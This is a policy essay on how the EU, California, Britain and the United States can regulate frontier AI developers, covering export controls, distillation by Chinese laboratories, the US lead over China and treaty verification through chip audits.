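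The EU regulates frontier developers that are mostly based elsewhere, and it has a larger market than any other government that does so. Its code of practice for general-purpose models is a useful test of the leverage that market provides, because companies could refuse to sign it. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

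Signing was fairly easy for the American companies because they already followed much of the safety chapter. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish such frameworks. The EU then turned that promise into something close to a duty and gave officials the power to check compliance.

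Some European practice has reached the United States. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) describes the federal law that Anthropic proposed in June. It would apply above 10^25 training operations, the European threshold, instead of the 10^26 in most American bills. Its $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents match California's law. This is one company's proposal, and Anthropic may have chosen the lower compute threshold for its own reasons. The safety tests that a developer runs for Brussels also benefit people elsewhere, because developers normally sell the same model everywhere.

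Companies have sometimes kept products out of Europe instead of changing them.

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Law or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | Competition rules |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI did not name one law |
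| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excludes companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |

All of these cases came before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they show how companies respond to European law in general. Three of the four products arrived within about five months. The threat to leave Europe has been even weaker. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave.

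The threat of losing access to one large market is enough to make a company test its models and report the results, but probably not to make it stop training larger ones. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. Spending $100 million on extra tests and documents is well worth it to keep $10 billion in sales. But if the EU ordered the company to stop training larger models anywhere, obeying could put the other $40 billion at risk, and the company would probably leave the European market instead.

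### Territory and California

California is a small part of the market for AI, but it has power over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because they are based there. Since January 2026, Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. These plans describe the model itself rather than the version Californians use, and anyone in the world can read them. Companies send their reports of safety incidents to state officials, so those reports are not public in the same way.

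Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another that it really follows. The law encourages this, because a company that wants to promise more than it requires can avoid fines over the extra promises by keeping them in a separate document.

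The first public dispute showed the same weakness, because it was about what OpenAI had meant by a rule it had written itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with strong hacking abilities, without certain safeguards. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording had been ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods.

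No large developer is known to have left California because of the act. Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he blamed a California law about schools and gender identity. A month later he supported Senate Bill 1047, the stricter AI bill. Moving would achieve little, because the act's coverage, like that bill's, does not depend on where a company has its headquarters.

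A frontier AI developer would find it hard to leave a country to avoid its regulator. The best-known AI company to have moved recently is Manus, whose founders took it from China to Singapore in 2025. Manus built agents on top of other companies' models, so it had no huge data centres to leave behind. A frontier developer that moved from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi would still need advanced chips, and the US government controls their export. It would also have to persuade its researchers to move, although they and copies of the model could cross a border more easily than the rest of the company.

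### Chips as a source of power

A government that cannot regulate a foreign developer may be able to regulate the few companies that the developer's chips depend on. Many of the most important are not American. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The United States claims power over some of their sales because the companies use American technology, but it needs their governments to cooperate.

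The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the controls had gaps from the start. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H800, to comply with them, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of these to train its V3 model. The United States closed that gap a year after the controls began. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. A frontier training run may need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, so the chips smuggled in a year could supply one if a single laboratory had them all, but they are probably scattered among many buyers. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the United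 States to stop this.

China still has far less computing power than the United States. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one between the two countries, and about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the top American laboratories' advantage at about 16 to one, even counting the computing power Chinese laboratories rent abroad. These figures are hard to reconcile, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from export controls, because American companies also have much more money to spend.

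The controls have been less effective at keeping Chinese models behind, because Chinese laboratories can learn from American ones. One way is distillation, in which they collect an American model's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. ChinaTalk reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies, and that in September it disclosed 151 million by Alibaba alone. Chinese companies can also buy last year's training data cheaply, copy methods that have already worked, and steal secrets.

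Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. When a programmer uses Claude to edit files and run tests, the actions are visible even if the reasoning is hidden, so a rival can train a model on them. A regulator could help without a treaty by requiring American companies to check who their customers are.

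### What the gap with China means for an American rule

Epoch AI's average American lead of seven months is based on model release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Trump told reporters in September that the lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), which is longer than the published estimates support.

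How much a slowdown would shorten this lead depends on where the lead comes from. ChinaTalk relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces it by about 6.5 months. If every halving of the advantage shortens the 13-month lead by the same amount, each of the four halvings from 16-fold to parity removes 3.25 months. The table uses this rule to estimate the lead if American laboratories gave up some of their computing power.

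| Computing power the Americans keep | Advantage | Lead with no distillation | Lead if distillation wins back half | Lead if distillation wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The change would take a long time to appear, and real progress is less regular than in the table. Still, the table shows why ChinaTalk thinks the United States could regulate without an agreement with China, and where that conclusion could fail. The United States keeps a lead in every column if it gives up half the computing power, but it has no lead if it gives up three-quarters and distillation stays as useful as it is now.

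Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by looking at research speed. He estimates that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, so a laboratory with 3.5 times as much does research about 1.9 times as fast. On that rule, an American laboratory that cut its research computing power to twice the Chinese level would still move about 1.4 times as fast and would have over 40% of its computing power free for safety, security and customers. He also argues that a slower pace might not set a laboratory back much, since accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release.

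Parrack's estimate is less reassuring if China combines its laboratories and the United States does not. If the United States has nine units of computing power to China's one, five American companies sharing it equally would have 1.8 each, against one for a single Chinese project. If American law then halved what each company could use, each would have 0.9, slightly less than the Chinese project. Parrack also warns that the lead would matter little if spies could steal a finished model, and American laboratories are not on track to defend themselves against a state.

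Delaying the release of models would reduce the American lead less than slowing research would. Suppose American companies had to hold each new model for six extra months while outsiders tested it. Chinese models would appear to catch up, but Chinese laboratories would also have no new American models to learn from during those months, so the real gap might stay the same. Amodei's proposals of 30 November include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor, which would slow American research. If it delayed research by the full 90 days each time, two generations of models would use up six months, nearly all of the lead on Epoch's measure, unless China slowed down too.

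Open-weight models are another limit on what an American rule can achieve. If Washington blocks an American model because it is too good at hacking, an open Chinese model with similar ability might appear about seven months later, and users could train away its safeguards. The delay could be longer, because Chinese laboratories cannot copy a model they never see. ChinaTalk estimates a delay of 13 or 14 months if China cannot follow the United States.

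A delay of seven to fourteen months helps more against some dangers than others. Software companies can find and fix many of the flaws in their products in that time if they get to use the blocked model first, which was the purpose of giving Mythos to selected security organisations. Protecting a population against a new virus takes longer. The United States could forbid American companies to host the Chinese model, but that would not remove it from private computers in the United States or abroad.

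### What four regulators could do

Imagine that an American developer finishes a model and its tests show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

**The United States** could block all access to the model. Its officials have already shown that they can shut off a model worldwide in an evening, though on disputed legal grounds. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would settle the legal question. But officials would first have to learn of the test result, and no federal law requires the company to report it.

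The European Union would probably know about the risk, because a developer that sells there has to assess it and document it for the AI Office. The Commission could demand that the company restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, and could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. That might persuade the company to fix the model for everybody, but if it did not, the company could still sell the unfixed model in other countries.

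California would see the company's published summary and could sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company had broken its own plan. The legislature could give the state power to block the release, since state courts have jurisdiction over the company's offices. But Congress could override that law, and a federal judge might object to one state deciding what the whole country can use.

Britain might be the first to find a problem with a model, because its AI Security Institute tests models early. The institute's staff could then warn the company and Washington. Parliament could ban the model in Britain, as Italy's regulator banned ChatGPT in Italy, but Britain has less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a ban would be a weak threat to most developers. The main exception is Google DeepMind, because British law applies directly to its London staff. Britain's success at the Seoul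 summit suggests that a mid-sized state can do more by persuading companies to make commitments than by imposing bans.

If a Chinese developer planned to publish a model's weights, none of the four jurisdictions could stop it. The United States could limit the company's access to chips beforehand and test the model afterwards, as it did with DeepSeek's. The EU could order European websites to remove the model, and its rules on dangerous models cover open ones, but it would struggle to collect a fine in China. California and Britain could do little more than study the model.

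| Regulator | Could stop | Could shape | Could only observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Any release by the largest American developers; most legal exports of advanced chips | Chinese progress, through chips and limits on distillation | Open-weight models already released |
| European Union | Sales in Europe | Testing and documents for models sold worldwide | Training outside Europe by companies that do not sell there |
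| California | Nothing under present law; releases by local companies if it passed a stronger one | What developers publish about their models | Chinese developers below its compute threshold |
| Britain | Sales in Britain, with a new law | Testing methods and international promises | Most training, and only with the developers' permission |

Only China's government could stop the Chinese release. The American and Chinese governments between them have direct power over nearly every frontier developer, with Mistral the best-known exception. An American regulator acting alone could therefore do a great deal about the most capable models while the American lead lasts, but a permanent limit needs both governments.

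### What a treaty would add

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the four levels of agreement with China that Amodei's essay proposes, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the American–Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles. The column objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but left out underground ones, which they could not.

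Treaty designs deal with this by limiting chips instead of speed. Barnett's scheme, for example, combines training limits, monitored data centres and inspections. Governments that did not trust the monitoring equipment could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but that would also end the income from running existing models.

Some checks don't have to reveal what a company is doing. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. If a site secretly diverts 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, an auditor who tests 500 at random has a 99% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip. But the method cannot find smuggled chips, which are unregistered, or chips in a military site that a government refuses to open. Barnett's limits on research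 would depend partly on regular interviews with researchers, and would be harder to verify than anything involving hardware.

A treaty also has to give countries a reason to join. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, and a Secure Chips Agreement. Under the agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's AI regulation. This would be a strong incentive for a country with no chip industry, such as the United Arab Emirates, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own industry and in 2025 told its largest technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that such institutions could take years or decades to build.

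China also objects to American proposals that would keep it behind. Amodei wants China to cooperate on slowing down, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from it so that the United States stays ahead. The state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering served no one's interest (The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026)). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade if that is needed for a deal that binds both sides. China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by cutting supplies of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

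Chip controls may therefore make it easier for the United States to regulate, but make a treaty harder to reach. According to the New Indian Express column, the country that is behind in the two-country model by Roussel and colleagues stops racing when it comes to believe a catastrophe would harm it more, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about accidents could help convince it of this, and requires no inspections.

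The United States and China made a small start in September, when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned further talks by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Trump also said he did not want to open up American AI to China while the United States was ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the nuclear test ban less than seven weeks later, but they had been negotiating the ban since 1958.
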